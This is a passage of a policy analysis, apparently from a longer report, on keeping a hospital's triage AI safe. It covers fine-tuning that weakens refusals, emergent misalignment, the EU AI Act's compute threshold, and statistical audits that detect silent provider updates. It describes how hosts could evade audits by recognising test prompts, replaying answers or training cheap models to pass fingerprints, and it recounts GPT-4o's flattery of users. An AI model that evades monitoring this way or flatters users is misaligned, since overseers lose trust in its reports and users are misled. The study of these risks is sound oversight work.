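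Suspected tampering is different, because the past error rate does little to predict what an attacker will do next. If the hospital has good evidence of a hidden trigger, it should probably switch the assistant off at once. This is much safer if the nurses have practised working without it. The hospital could then go back to an earlier version it knows is clean, if it has its own copy or the provider still offers one.

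## How much a small modification can change a model

Version approval is based on the idea that changing a model can invalidate its earlier test results. If ordinary fine-tuning had no effect on safety, the hospital could train its triage assistant on cases of sprained ankles and keep relying on the earlier results. Researchers have measured this effect since 2023 and have mostly found that fine-tuning weakens a model's safeguards, but by amounts that vary enormously between models.

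### Harmless data and weaker safeguards

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, such as those for help with fraud or malware. In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) tested whether those refusals survive further training on harmless data. They fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and Meta's Llama-2-7b-Chat on Alpaca, a public set of everyday instructions and answers. They gave each model 330 harmful instructions before and after fine-tuning, and had GPT-4 score the harmfulness of the answers from 1 to 5. The share of answers scored 5, the most harmful, rose from 5.5% to 31.8% for GPT-3.5 Turbo and from 0.3% to 16.1% for Llama. Fine-tuning on Dolly, another harmless dataset, caused somewhat smaller rises.

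Those models are obsolete, but newer ones show the same weakness. In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models of 3 to 8 billion parameters on up to five kinds of harmless data, then measured how often each model refused harmful requests, averaged over seven standard tests. The table shows how many percentage points the refusal rate fell.

| Training data | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-3.2-3B | Gemma-3-4B | Qwen3-4B |
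|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 2.8 | 5.6 | 0.0 | 4.6 |
| Code | 29.2 | 64.5 | 22.9 | 0.3 |
| General instructions | 39.9 | 44.2 | 26.4 | 31.1 |
| Medical | 23.8 | 15.7 | not tested | not tested |
| Legal | 28.4 | 35.9 | not tested | not tested |

Fifteen of the 16 models refused less often after fine-tuning. The kind of training data was a poor predictor of the damage. Training on code barely affected the Qwen model but cut the smaller Llama model's refusals from 78.1% to 13.6%. Seth and colleagues conclude that someone has to measure each deployed model, which is the main claim behind version approval. They work for Lexsi Labs, a company that publishes tools for repairing such models. Each figure comes from a single training run, so a gap of two or three points might disappear in a second run, but the Llama model's 64-point fall almost certainly would not.

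Fine-tuning on very little data can seriously weaken a model's safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on just 100 harmless examples, chosen to conflict as little as possible with the models' safety training. Afterwards, more than 52% of harmful requests succeeded under every form of safety training they tested. Before the fine-tuning, some of the models had complied with none of those requests.

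Some average effects are smaller. In *SafeGene* (2026), fine-tuning five model families on four ordinary tasks raised the average success rate of attacks from 32.2% to 39.9%. About a third of attacks already succeeded before fine-tuning, so these models had less resistance to lose.

Medical models are closest to the hospital's case, and the results for them conflict. *When Medical Safety Alignment Fails* (2026) tested a Llama model and two medical versions of it on high-risk medical questions. On a measure of unsafe responses, the original scored 1.6, one medical version scored 4.8, and the other, UltraMedical, scored 61.2. But in *Benchmarking the Safety of Large Language Models for Robotic Health Attendant Control* (2026), medical fine-tuning consistently made UltraMedical safer, while it made three other medical models less safe. A regulator who ran only one of these tests could approve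 a model that would fail the other.

The strongest objection to this evidence is that most of these experiments measure refusals, while approval for triage depends on whether the assistant misses urgent patients. A triage nurse has no reason to make harmful requests, such as asking for malware. After Seth and colleagues fine-tuned a small Llama model on 8,000 conversations between patients and doctors, its refusals on one standard test fell by 29.5 points, but its score on medical exam questions held steady. The hospital could fairly say that such a model was still fit for triage.

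That reply works only after somebody has tested the new version at its job, and general tests can miss the failure that matters. In another case, Seth and colleagues trained a model on 1,035 loan decisions to advise on credit risk. The quality of its decisions improved, and its refusal rate on ordinary harmful requests fell by only four points. But while the original model had refused only 8% of prompts that pushed it towards unlawful discrimination, the new version refused none, and the share of answers that cited traits such as sex or religion rose from 67% to 96%. A lender that ran only the general tests might have put the model into use.

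### Narrow training with broad effects

In February 2025, researchers reported a result now known as emergent misalignment. Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 coding tasks in which every answer contained a security flaw and no warning about it. The resulting model also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, such as saying that AI should enslave humans, which the researchers had not expected. On a set of eight selected questions, 20% of its answers were misaligned, compared with none from the original GPT-4o. The rate for the later GPT-4.1 was about 50%.

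Training on flawed code wasn't enough by itself to cause this. A model did not become broadly misaligned when the user in its training examples asked for insecure code for a purpose such as teaching, and neither did a model trained on secure code. Betley and colleagues think the apparent intent behind the answers makes the difference.

Later work supports a related explanation, that bad examples strengthen a general tendency the model already has. This would explain why the effects spread so far beyond the subject of the training. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports a pattern of internal activity, in a Qwen model with 14 billion parameters, that was common to four unrelated kinds of bad training data. The pattern was present before any fine-tuning, and suppressing it throughout fine-tuning reduced the rate of misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero.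 The experiment is convincing, but it was done on only one model.

How often the effect occurs is less settled. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, point out that the original 20% came from questions chosen because they produced interesting answers, and that the rate was 6% on 48 questions fixed in advance. They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then trained 12 open-weight models on the same kind of insecure code, twice each. Only two showed the effect both times, and three more showed it once. The two consistent models each had more than 200 billion parameters, and the effect grew with size across all the models.

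Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, found no clear link with size. They trained eight open-weight models on 13 datasets known to cause the effect, and tested them on 3,202 items covering eight behaviours, such as deception and discrimination. For each behaviour, they measured how far the model had moved towards the worst possible result:

$$\Delta = \frac{r_{\text{after}} - r_{\text{before}}}{1 - r_{\text{before}}}$$

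Here $r$ is the share of answers that show the behaviour. If a model deceived users in 20% of its answers before training and 60% after, $\Delta$ would be 0.4 divided by 0.8, or 0.5. The average $\Delta$ ranged from 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B to 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B. The largest model tested had 70 billion parameters, while the link that Schreiber and Goldstein found came mostly from models with more than 200 billion, so both results may be right.

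The results from Domingues and colleagues are not enough to approve Qwen3.8-27B as safe to fine-tune. They used a common method that takes little compute and trains a small add-on to the weights. Because of this model's unusual design, the add-on did not apply to much of it, and another method might have changed the model more. They also trained each combination only once.

When Domingues and colleagues trained comparison models on the same prompts with good answers, broad misalignment hardly appeared. This fits poorly with the large falls in refusals that Seth and colleagues measured after harmless training, though the training and the tests differed. Emergent misalignment is probably a smaller risk to the hospital than weakened refusals, as long as its past triage decisions were sound. The risk is greater if many of them were wrong, since all 12 models that Schreiber and Goldstein trained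 on reckless medical advice became misaligned. Most of these experiments used bad answers written at least partly by other models, so they provide little evidence of how many errors in real hospital records would cause misalignment.

### Repairs and their limits

Schreiber and Goldstein think developers can mostly avoid emergent misalignment by stopping the training earlier. They saved copies of the models during training and found that, on average, a model had learned 93% of the coding task before it became misaligned. In five of seven cases, they could stop before misalignment appeared and still keep at least 90% of the skill. OpenAI's customers can't stop a training run partway, so Schreiber and Goldstein slowed GPT-4o's learning instead, which removed about three quarters of the misalignment with little loss of skill at the task.

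Betley and colleagues doubt that stopping early is a dependable fix. The Qwen model they followed kept improving at its task after its misalignment had begun to grow. *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026) reports that changing the training schedule did not clearly produce a better-aligned model that had learned its task equally well. With medical data, Schreiber and Goldstein themselves never managed to avoid misalignment while keeping 90% of the skill, which isn't surprising, since the task was to give reckless advice. Early stopping is worth trying, but a hospital shouldn't be able to keep its approval merely by promising to stop early.

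A repair can also hide the problem. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested three common repairs, including mixing good data into the bad and training the model on good behaviour afterwards. The repaired models looked fine in standard tests but became misaligned again in certain contexts. Betley and colleagues similarly found more misalignment when a question's format resembled that of the training data. Tests of the fine-tuned triage assistant should therefore include notes laid out exactly like the records it learned from.

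Repairs for weakened refusals have had mixed results too. Qi and colleagues added up to 1,000 examples of safe behaviour to the Alpaca data, which lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of worst-scoring answers from 31.8% to around 20%, still far above the original 5.5%. The add-on in *SafeGene* did better. It reduced the rate of successful attacks to 28.4%, below the rate before fine-tuning, with no loss of accuracy at the task.

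Seth and colleagues compared many repairs under the same conditions. One raised the smaller Llama model's refusals of harmful requests from 13.6% to 99.1%, though a model that refuses so often may also refuse many harmless requests. Several defences applied during fine-tuning barely helped, including one designed to resist tampering. Another repair reduced a model's score on maths problems to zero. Because a repair is a modification, the repaired model needs the same tests as any other new version.

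### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

A developer could avoid much of this if its safeguards lasted through later training. The method with the best evidence so far is leaving dangerous material out of the original training data. Tse and colleagues cite studies in which models trained on filtered data resisted attempts to restore the missing knowledge far better than models patched afterwards, and did no worse on unrelated tasks. But researchers don't yet know which texts give a model which abilities, so a developer can't be sure it has removed the right texts.

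Developers can also try to make a finished model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge. Tse and colleagues report that this tends to obscure the knowledge without removing it, and that a small amount of later fine-tuning can undo the best current methods, even when the new data is unrelated to that knowledge. The hospital could reverse such a safeguard by accident. These defences can also look more durable in tests than they are, so a regulator shouldn't accept a developer's word that a model is tamper-resistant.

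Two newer ideas would suit an integrity condition better. One keeps a dangerous ability in a separate part of the model, which the developer can leave out when publishing the weights. The other encrypts the weights so that nobody can run or modify them without an authorised key. This protection would itself enforce part of the condition. Researchers have demonstrated the first idea only at small scale, and nobody has yet shown that the second works for the largest models.

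Even perfect filtering of the training data would do little to protect the triage assistant. A developer can leave out pathogen research, but removing documents would not stop a later version of the assistant from underrating chest pain.

### The one-third rule

Under the EU's AI Act, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model becomes a provider itself if it significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Providers must document their model, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) generally treat the change as significant if the modification used more than a third of the computing power that went into training the original.

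A standard approximation shows how high that is. Training a model takes about six operations per parameter for each token, a token being a word or part of one:

$$C \approx 6 \times N \times D$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, $N$ the number of parameters and $D$ the number of tokens. Suppose the developer trained the triage assistant's 70-billion-parameter model on 15 trillion tokens. The hospital then fine-tunes it on 10 million tokens, which would be tens of thousands of past triage notes.

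| | Tokens | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Original training | 15 trillion | 6.3 × 10²⁴ |
| One-third threshold | 5 trillion | 2.1 × 10²⁴ |
| Threshold if the original's computing power is unknown | 79 billion | 3.3 × 10²² |
| The hospital's fine-tuning | 10 million | 4.2 × 10¹⁸ |

The hospital is 500,000 times below the threshold. Because it trains the same model, the number of parameters cancels out, and the rule depends only on whether the new data is more than a third the size of the original data. To cross the threshold, the hospital would need more than five trillion tokens of triage notes, which no hospital has.

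The third row applies when the modifier doesn't know how much computing power was used to train the original and can't estimate it. According to Freshfields, a law firm, the threshold is then a third of 10²⁵ operations for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for any other. The second figure applies here, since the Act presumes systemic risk only above 10²⁵. Oddly, a company that trained the model on 100 billion tokens would be above the threshold if the developer had kept its figures secret, but well below it if the developer had published them.

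The European Commission deliberately set the threshold high so that companies can build on existing models without an excessive regulatory burden, and it expects most fine-tuning to fall outside the rule. A modifier that crosses the threshold has to document only its own changes and new training data.

The duties are much heavier if the original model poses systemic risk. The modified model then also counts as having high-impact capabilities, according to the law firm Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. The modifier must evaluate it, reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect it against attack. These are the duties that might reveal that a safeguard has been lost. But the fallback threshold for such a model is 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations, just over half of what the example's original training took, and few companies other than large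 AI developers could pay for that much computation.

The threshold is reasonable for paperwork, since a company that adds trillions of tokens has a lot of new data to describe and new copyright questions to answer, while the hospital has very little of either. But it fails as a measure of safety because it misses small changes that do harm. The 100 harmless examples in *When Safety Routing Breaks* were enough to break a model's refusals. If the 6,000 flawed coding tasks ran to 500 tokens each, training the 70-billion-parameter model on them would fall below one-millionth of the threshold. The rule would also catch some harmless changes, such as teaching a model several new languages from six trillion tokens of text.

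The threshold also applies only to downstream companies. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that, under the guidelines, further training by the original provider is part of the same model's lifecycle and never creates a new model. The provider must keep its documentation up to date, but it could retrain the triage model as heavily as it liked without crossing any threshold.

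The guidelines aren't binding, and the Commission says it will still assess individual cases, so it could in principle treat a small but dangerous modification as significant. The hospital would also face the separate test for high-risk systems once those rules apply. But a company that fine-tuned a general chatbot into a companion app would probably trigger neither test, so neither would require it to check whether the chatbot still responded safely to a suicidal user.

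### Testing behaviour instead

A regulator could base the trigger for a full reassessment on behaviour. Anyone who changed a model's weights would run a fixed set of tests on the old and new versions, and reassessment would follow only if the new one did worse by more than a set margin. Most of the maths-trained models in the table would probably pass, though the Llama model that lost 64.5 points would fail. Tse and colleagues similarly recommend that developers of open-weight models retest the affected parts after any material change to the training data, training methods, model design or tools.

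This would cost much less than a formal assessment, even with scoring the answers included. Suppose the tester used all 3,202 items from Domingues and colleagues and collected ten answers of 500 tokens to each. Producing a token takes about a third of the computing power of training on one, so generating the answers would take roughly half as much computing power as the hospital's fine-tuning did.

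Choosing the tests is harder. After medical fine-tuning, the larger Llama model in *SafeTune* refused 79.5% of harmful requests on one standard test and 22.1% on another, so the choice of test could decide whether it kept its approval. Refusal tests would also miss much emergent misalignment, because the models that Betley and colleagues trained on insecure code typically still refused openly harmful requests. A single overall score can also hide differences between models. Domingues and colleagues compared pairs of fine-tuned models with identical scores on the usual questions for emergent misalignment and found that 68% of the pairs differed substantially on at least one behaviour.

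The most important test for the triage assistant is therefore the one closest to its work, such as the 5,000 old notes, with separate results for children and other groups it might fail. A few general tests should accompany it, including harmless requests, so that a model can't pass by refusing everything. The margin also has to allow for chance, because two equally safe versions can easily differ by two or three points on 330 prompts.

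Some of the test questions should stay secret, as in the government's tests of its contractors. Inspecting the training data can't replace testing. In *Language models transmit behavioural traits through hidden signals in data*, researchers had a misaligned model generate lists of numbers, then removed any numbers with bad associations, such as 666. Training another model on the remaining numbers could still make it misaligned, even though an inspector reading them would have seen nothing wrong.

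Behavioural tests would miss some hidden triggers as well, but they are a much better guide to safety than the computing power used to modify a model. The EU could keep its threshold for documentation and add a short test whenever someone changes the weights of a model that people rely on. The company that sells the fine-tuning service has both versions of the model, so it could run the general tests automatically and leave the hospital to check the triage notes. The hospital can start the tests when it fine-tunes the assistant itself, but if the provider changes the model without telling anyone, the hospital has to notice the change before it can start them.

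## Whether outsiders can detect a provider's silent updates

A ban on unauthorised changes binds only honest providers if nobody else can tell when a change has happened. A hospital that sends its notes to a model on a provider's servers sees only the answers. It doesn't have the model's weights, so it can't compute a hash to check whether they have changed. If the provider makes a silent update, changing the model or its settings without telling users, the hospital has to infer this from the answers.

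Outsiders can now often tell, for a few cents, that a hosted model has changed, but they usually can't tell what changed or whether the change did any harm.

### What can change behind one name

The hospital's software requests a model by name, and the provider can attach that name to any model. Abraham and Bucknall (2026), in *Silent Updates*, give the example of the Chinese developer DeepSeek, whose release notes record ten releases behind the name "deepseek-chat" over nineteen months. Customers who read the notes knew about the releases, but the name stayed the same throughout.

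The provider can keep such a name while changing any part of the system, from the weights and their numerical precision to the system prompt and the filters. It can also route requests between several models, for example by sending some to a smaller one when its servers are busy. A nurse sees only that a note gets a different rating from last week, and cannot tell which of these changes caused it.

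Ratings also vary when the model has not changed, so one odd answer is weak evidence of an update. Models generate text partly at random, and even with the randomness turned down, an answer can depend on which other requests the server is handling.

A model can still change greatly while keeping the same name. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes a study in which Kirgis and colleagues tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart. By the second test, the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

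### Four incidents

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which 500 million people were using each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the company did not announce the update because it expected the change to be "fairly subtle". The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. It had done well in OpenAI's standard tests and in a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released it. By Sunday OpenAI could see the problem, and it changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about 24 hours.

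Three weeks later, on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of xAI's Grok bot on X without authorization. The new prompt included an instruction to give a particular response on a political topic, according to a company statement quoted by VentureBeat, and the bot kept bringing up "white genocide". Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'* reports that the edit bypassed xAI's review process. xAI promised to publish its prompts, add checks and have a team monitor Grok's answers around the clock. This was clearly tampering, though it didn't change the weights. Publishing the prompts helps, but outsiders still can't confirm that the published prompt is the one in use.

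In September 2025, Anthropic blamed three technical faults for the worse answers Claude had been giving since August: some requests went to the wrong servers, some outputs contained odd characters or broken code, and the system picked poor responses too often (The Decoder, *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop*). One fault affected Claude Sonnet 4 from 5 August to 4 September (Willison 2025, *Anthropic status*). At the peak, 16% of requests to that model were getting worse answers (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues 2026, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*). Nobody at Anthropic had decided to change how Claude behaved, so a duty to announce planned changes would not have helped.

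A comparable case followed in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces users' complaints to three changes:

- On 4 March, Anthropic reduced how much the model reasons by default, and told users so in the product.
- On 26 March, it released a change meant to make idle sessions cheaper to resume. A bug made the tool discard Claude's earlier reasoning on every turn, so Claude became forgetful.
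- On 16 April, it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. The line had passed weeks of internal testing, but a broader set of tests later showed a 3% drop on one evaluation.

Anthropic had reversed or fixed all three changes by 20 April. Its own tests did not reproduce the complaints at first, partly because each change affected different users at different times.

In both Claude cases, customers noticed before the company's tests detected anything. This is a good reason to let outsiders monitor models, though complaints alone are a poor way to detect changes. Anthropic found the early ones hard to distinguish from the complaints it always receives.

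Three of the four incidents happened in finished products: ChatGPT, the Grok bot and Claude Code. Anthropic also sells developers direct access to the models behind Claude Code, and it says the 2026 incident did not affect that service. An auditor who tested only the direct service would have found nothing wrong. The hospital should therefore test the assistant its nurses use, not just the underlying model.

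### How a statistical audit works

Since single answers vary, an auditor compares large collections of them. The procedure goes roughly like this:

1. The auditor fixes a set of prompts and settings.
2. It collects many answers to each prompt from a source it trusts. This could be a copy of the published weights, the developer's official service, or the same service on the day a regulator approved it.
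3. Later, it sends the same prompts to the service under test and collects a second set of answers.
4. It calculates one number for how far apart the two sets are.
5. It shuffles all the answers together, deals them at random into two new sets, and calculates the number again. It does this perhaps a thousand times.
6. It counts how often the shuffled sets were at least as far apart as the real ones. If this happened in fewer than 5% of the shuffles, it reports a difference.

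The shuffling works because, if nothing has changed, it makes no difference which set an answer came from. The comparison in the last two steps is a two-sample test.

Auditors can choose among many measures of distance. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, count the positions at which two answers to the same prompt have the same character. They average this count over pairs of answers and combine the averages:

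$$D = \bar{k}(R,R) + \bar{k}(T,T) - 2\,\bar{k}(R,T)$$

Here $R$ is the reference set, $T$ is the test set, and $\bar{k}$ is the average number of matching positions. Suppose two reference answers match at 60 positions on average, and so do two test answers, but a reference answer and a test answer match at 50. Then $D$ is 60 + 60 − 2 × 50, or 20. If both sets came from the same model, $D$ would be close to zero.

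The reference set has to be collected before the system changes. A hospital that starts collecting answers after its nurses complain has nothing to compare them with, unless the old version is still available. A regulator that wants to enforce an integrity condition should therefore collect a reference set on the day it grants permission.

### How many answers an auditor needs

Suppose the triage assistant rates one borderline note as urgent 80% of the time, and after a silent update it does so only 70% of the time. The auditor accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm and wants an 80% chance of catching the change. A standard approximation gives the number of answers it needs on each side:

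$$n \approx \frac{(1.96+0.84)^2 \times (0.8 \times 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.3)}{(0.8-0.7)^2} \approx 290$$

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and the 0.84 from the 80% chance. Other cases need more answers:

| What the auditor wants to catch | Answers needed on each side |
|---|---|
| A fall from 80% to 70% | 290 |
| A fall from 80% to 75% | 1,090 |
| A rise in missed strokes from 2% to 3% | 3,800 |
| A fall from 80% to 70% that affects only 16% of requests | 10,100 |

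The last row assumes that 16% of requests reach the faulty version, the share that Anthropic's faults affected at their peak. The overall rate then falls only from 80% to 78.4%, and the auditor needs about 35 times as many answers to detect the drop. This helps explain how such a fault could last for weeks.

False alarms are the other difficulty. If the hospital ran 50 such tests a day, each with a 5% risk of a false alarm, it would get an average of 2.5 false alarms a day even if the provider never changed anything. Its staff would soon ignore the alarms. Lowering the risk to 0.1% per test would reduce the average to one every 20 days, but each test would then need about 630 answers on each side.

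A better approach combines the evidence from all the prompts into one verdict. Gao and colleagues did this with 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In simulations, their test typically detected a change, such as lower precision or a hidden watermark, about 77% of the time.

### What the audits found

In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues tested 31 endpoints, which are addresses where a company serves a particular model. Nine companies were offering four of Meta's Llama models through them, and because Meta had published the weights, the researchers could produce reference answers themselves. An endpoint failed only if its answers differed from those of both the full-precision weights and a common lower-precision version. Eleven failed, and some were as far from Meta's weights as a different model would have been. The paper discloses that Liang, one of the researchers, co-founded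 Together AI, whose endpoints passed every test. The services tested have since changed, so the result is mainly of historical interest.

That audit compared endpoints with a reference. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) instead looked for silent updates by comparing each endpoint with itself over time. It checked 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. Each request sent the letter "x" and asked for one token in reply, along with the log probabilities, which show how likely the model was to choose each of the leading candidates. These numbers carry far more information than the token itself. The researchers averaged them over 24 requests and compared the averages with those from the next 24.

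They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. Monitoring all the endpoints took about 375,000 hourly checks, or 42.8 years of combined observation, so a 5% threshold would have produced nearly 19,000 false alarms. They instead required both a jump of at least twelve standard deviations and a large absolute shift, so few of the 37 are likely to be noise.

Only about a quarter of the endpoints accessible through OpenRouter, a gateway to many companies' models, return log probabilities. In 2026, Chauvin and colleagues published a method that needs only the model's text output. It looks for prompts where two first words are almost equally likely. Even at the lowest randomness setting, the model alternates between the two, but a tiny change to its weights makes it favour one of them. The researchers used this method to monitor 53 endpoints for 23 days and found lasting changes on eight.

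Resellers appear to be less reliable than official providers at delivering the model they advertise. *Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied "shadow" services, which resell access to models such as GPT-5 without the developer's permission. On a test of medical questions, Google's Gemini-2.5-flash scored about 84% through the official service and about 37% through the shadow services. *Ventor-QTest* (2026) compared six third-party routes to a model with the official one and found differences in all six, but none when it compared the official route with itself.

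| Audit | Endpoints tested | Compared with | Deviated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues | 31 | Published weights | 11 (35%) |
| Chauvin and colleagues, log probabilities | 189 | The same endpoint earlier | 29 (15%) |
| Chauvin and colleagues, text only | 53 | The same endpoint earlier | 8 (15%) |
| Zhang and colleagues | 24, all shadow services | Fingerprints of known models | 11 (46%) |
| *Ventor-QTest* | 6 third-party routes | The official route | 6 (100%) |

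Together, the audits show that undisclosed differences are common among companies that host other developers' models. Averaging their figures would be a mistake, because only the two studies by Chauvin and colleagues measured change over time. Those two studies' 15% figures match by coincidence, since one study lasted months and the other 23 days.

The evidence of silent changes by large developers is much weaker. The log-probability study detected 37 suspected changes, 34 of them to open-weight models and none on OpenAI's 19 endpoints. A hospital that buys directly from a large developer probably faces fewer silent changes than one that buys the cheapest access to an open model.

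Hardly any of the suspected changes have been confirmed. When Chauvin and colleagues asked four companies about theirs, two didn't reply and two declined to share details, though one of those, Nebius, said it makes changes regularly. In the 2026 study, one change matched an entry in Together AI's public list of changes, so it was real but not silent. The company had redirected requests for an old Mistral model to a different one.

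### What an alarm means

A positive result from a statistical test shows only that the answers differ, not why. *AgentProv* (2026) examined nine endpoints on OpenRouter and found that five billed for more input than the researchers had sent, which suggests that the host was adding a hidden prompt. The test from *Model Equality Testing* flagged all five, but it was impossible to tell whether the host had also swapped the model. *DiFR* (2025) also lists harmless causes of differing answers, such as a different template for formatting conversations.

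Somebody should have authorised a hidden prompt too, so an alarm set off by one is still relevant to an integrity condition. But an alarm should start an inquiry and not suspend the system automatically, because a host could otherwise lose its permission for replacing a graphics card.

The most sensitive methods may also help detect tampering. In laboratory tests, the log-probability method could detect a model fine-tuned on a single example. An attacker who plants a hidden trigger by fine-tuning must change the weights, which would probably shift the model's response to "x" slightly. The auditor might notice the tampering without knowing the trigger, which is rarely possible with ordinary safety tests. But Chauvin and colleagues did not test this on a model with a hidden trigger, and their method was much worse at detecting fine-tuning that trains only a small add-on.

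A sensible arrangement would be to run a cheap, sensitive test every hour. When it raised an alarm, the hospital would run its 5,000 old notes through the model to see whether triage had got worse. At GPT-4.1's prices, hourly checks with log probabilities would cost 14 cents a year, compared with $146 for the method from *Model Equality Testing*. *Forty Questions* (2026) reports an audit of 104 endpoints that cost $7.20. Not every hospital would have to test endpoints itself, since *Token Arena* (2026) describes a public benchmark that labels them as faithful, drifted, or modified.

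### Pinned versions and their expiry

Customers can avoid some silent updates by pinning a version, which means requesting a specific dated release instead of whichever is newest. The hospital would request "triage-2026-03-01", for example, instead of "triage-latest", and could then test the next release before switching to it. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes automatic gates that block an update until it passes the customer's own tests.

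Abraham and Bucknall checked what nine developers offered, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. All nine had dated or numbered versions, and five documented a version that customers could pin. Only two published a list showing which dated version each general name currently pointed to. None of the seven that also ran a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

Pinning a model fixes the name of the version, but the provider can still change the filters or the servers. Pinning Claude Sonnet 4 would not have protected anyone from the faults of August 2025, which were in the infrastructure. Filters can also differ depending on where customers buy access. Microsoft's Azure, for example, applies default content filters to OpenAI's models that OpenAI's own service does not apply.

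Customers also have to trust that the provider is giving them the dated version. Abraham and Bucknall found no developer that let an outsider confirm that an answer came from the model described in its safety report. In some cases, the report doesn't identify the version. OpenAI's report on GPT-5 refers to "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while its customers choose between dated releases. Anthropic came closest by stating in its report on Claude Opus 4.7 that it ran the evaluations on the final released version, though some of the figures come from other internal versions.

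One host, Replicate, does better because it identifies each deployment by a hash of its contents and keeps old versions available. An auditor can record the hash and ask for exactly the same version later. This shows the practice is feasible. However, the host supplies the hash, so a dishonest host could report the right one while running something else.

Every pin expires when the provider retires the version. A cloud company sometimes keeps a model longer than its developer does. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own service on 20 April 2026, while Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later. A hospital could use that time to test a replacement. It should also find out what will happen to requests for the old name. Groq, another host, automatically passes such requests to a newer model. An error message would be more inconvenient but safer, since the hospital would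 know that its approved model was gone.

### How a provider could fool an auditor

A provider that wanted to hide a change could try to recognise the auditor's requests, since few customers send the letter "x" every hour. In *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026) use requests that are nearly as conspicuous, repeatedly asking a model to choose from a short list of letters, numbers or colours. Models differ distinctively in which options they tend to choose, so 250 requests costing less than five cents were usually enough to tell 16 models apart. But Miao and colleagues acknowledge that a reseller could spot such questions and send only those to the genuine model. It could also store old answers and replay them.

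Mixing is harder to detect. If a provider sent every tenth request to a cheaper model, the auditor would need far more answers, as in the example with 16% of requests. *Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a test that detects mixing better than earlier ones, but it works only for models with published weights. A provider could also train the cheaper model to imitate the expensive one on audit questions. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) cites work showing that a weaker model can pass fingerprint tests this way.

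The hospital's best defence is to make its tests look like its normal work. It could replay old notes through its usual account at the usual times, mixed in with new patients' notes, so the provider could not easily recognise the tests and treat them differently. But ordinary notes are less sensitive to updates than specially chosen prompts, so the hospital would need more of them.

Chauvin and colleagues point out that cheating is also risky for the provider, because selective treatment could create inconsistencies elsewhere and being caught would damage a company's reputation more than an undisclosed update would. This risk probably deters Anthropic or Google but is unlikely to deter an anonymous reseller. Individuals without transparent identities ran 15 of the 17 shadow services that Zhang and colleagues identified.

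A provider can also obstruct auditors openly. In September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, which made one-token tests impossible there. The reason may have been unrelated to audits. Six of the nine developers that Abraham and Bucknall studied have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could be read that way. Cohere, which had one of the best scores for transparency, explicitly forbids benchmarking. Abraham and Bucknall propose legal protection for people who test models in good faith for research or auditing. A regulator could also make consent to such tests a condition of permission, which seems reasonable, since a provider that wants hospitals to rely on its model should let them check it.

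### Why providers don't announce every change

The best reason to change a system without notice is security. An urgent fix can't wait, and announcing it could show attackers what to try on systems that don't have it yet. Other failures can also need a fast fix. OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt within hours of recognising that GPT-4o had become overly flattering, and a mandatory waiting period would have left millions of people using the flawed version.

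Providers also make many changes that they don't think of as changes to the model, such as replacing hardware, updating the software that runs the model and moving requests between data centres. Announcing all of these would make the few important notices hard to find. But providers sometimes misjudge which changes are important. OpenAI thought its GPT-4o update was too subtle to announce, and Anthropic's system prompt line had passed weeks of tests. OpenAI has since promised to announce even subtle updates to the models in ChatGPT.

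A host that lowers a model's precision to save money has a weaker excuse for not disclosing it, since it has no security reason for secrecy and customers may be paying for the higher-precision version. Together AI publishes the precision at which it runs each model, so disclosure is practical.

Security justifies only a delay in telling customers about a fix. A contract could require the provider to keep a log of its changes. The provider could then record the fix in the log and let customers see the entry a week or two later. Abraham and Bucknall similarly want providers to log every change to prompts, filters, routing and tools, and to disclose each one within a fixed period. They would reserve a full new evaluation for changes that shift a model's abilities or refusals beyond a set threshold.

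Such a log would make outside audits much more useful, because the hospital could compare its alarms with the entries. An alarm on 3 June that matched a logged security fix would need only a quick check of the old notes. If no entry matched, the provider would have to explain the alarm. It might say that it had only replaced some hardware, which the hospital could not verify from statistics alone. The hospital would need proof from the hardware itself of which model was running.

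## Whether an operator can prove which model is running

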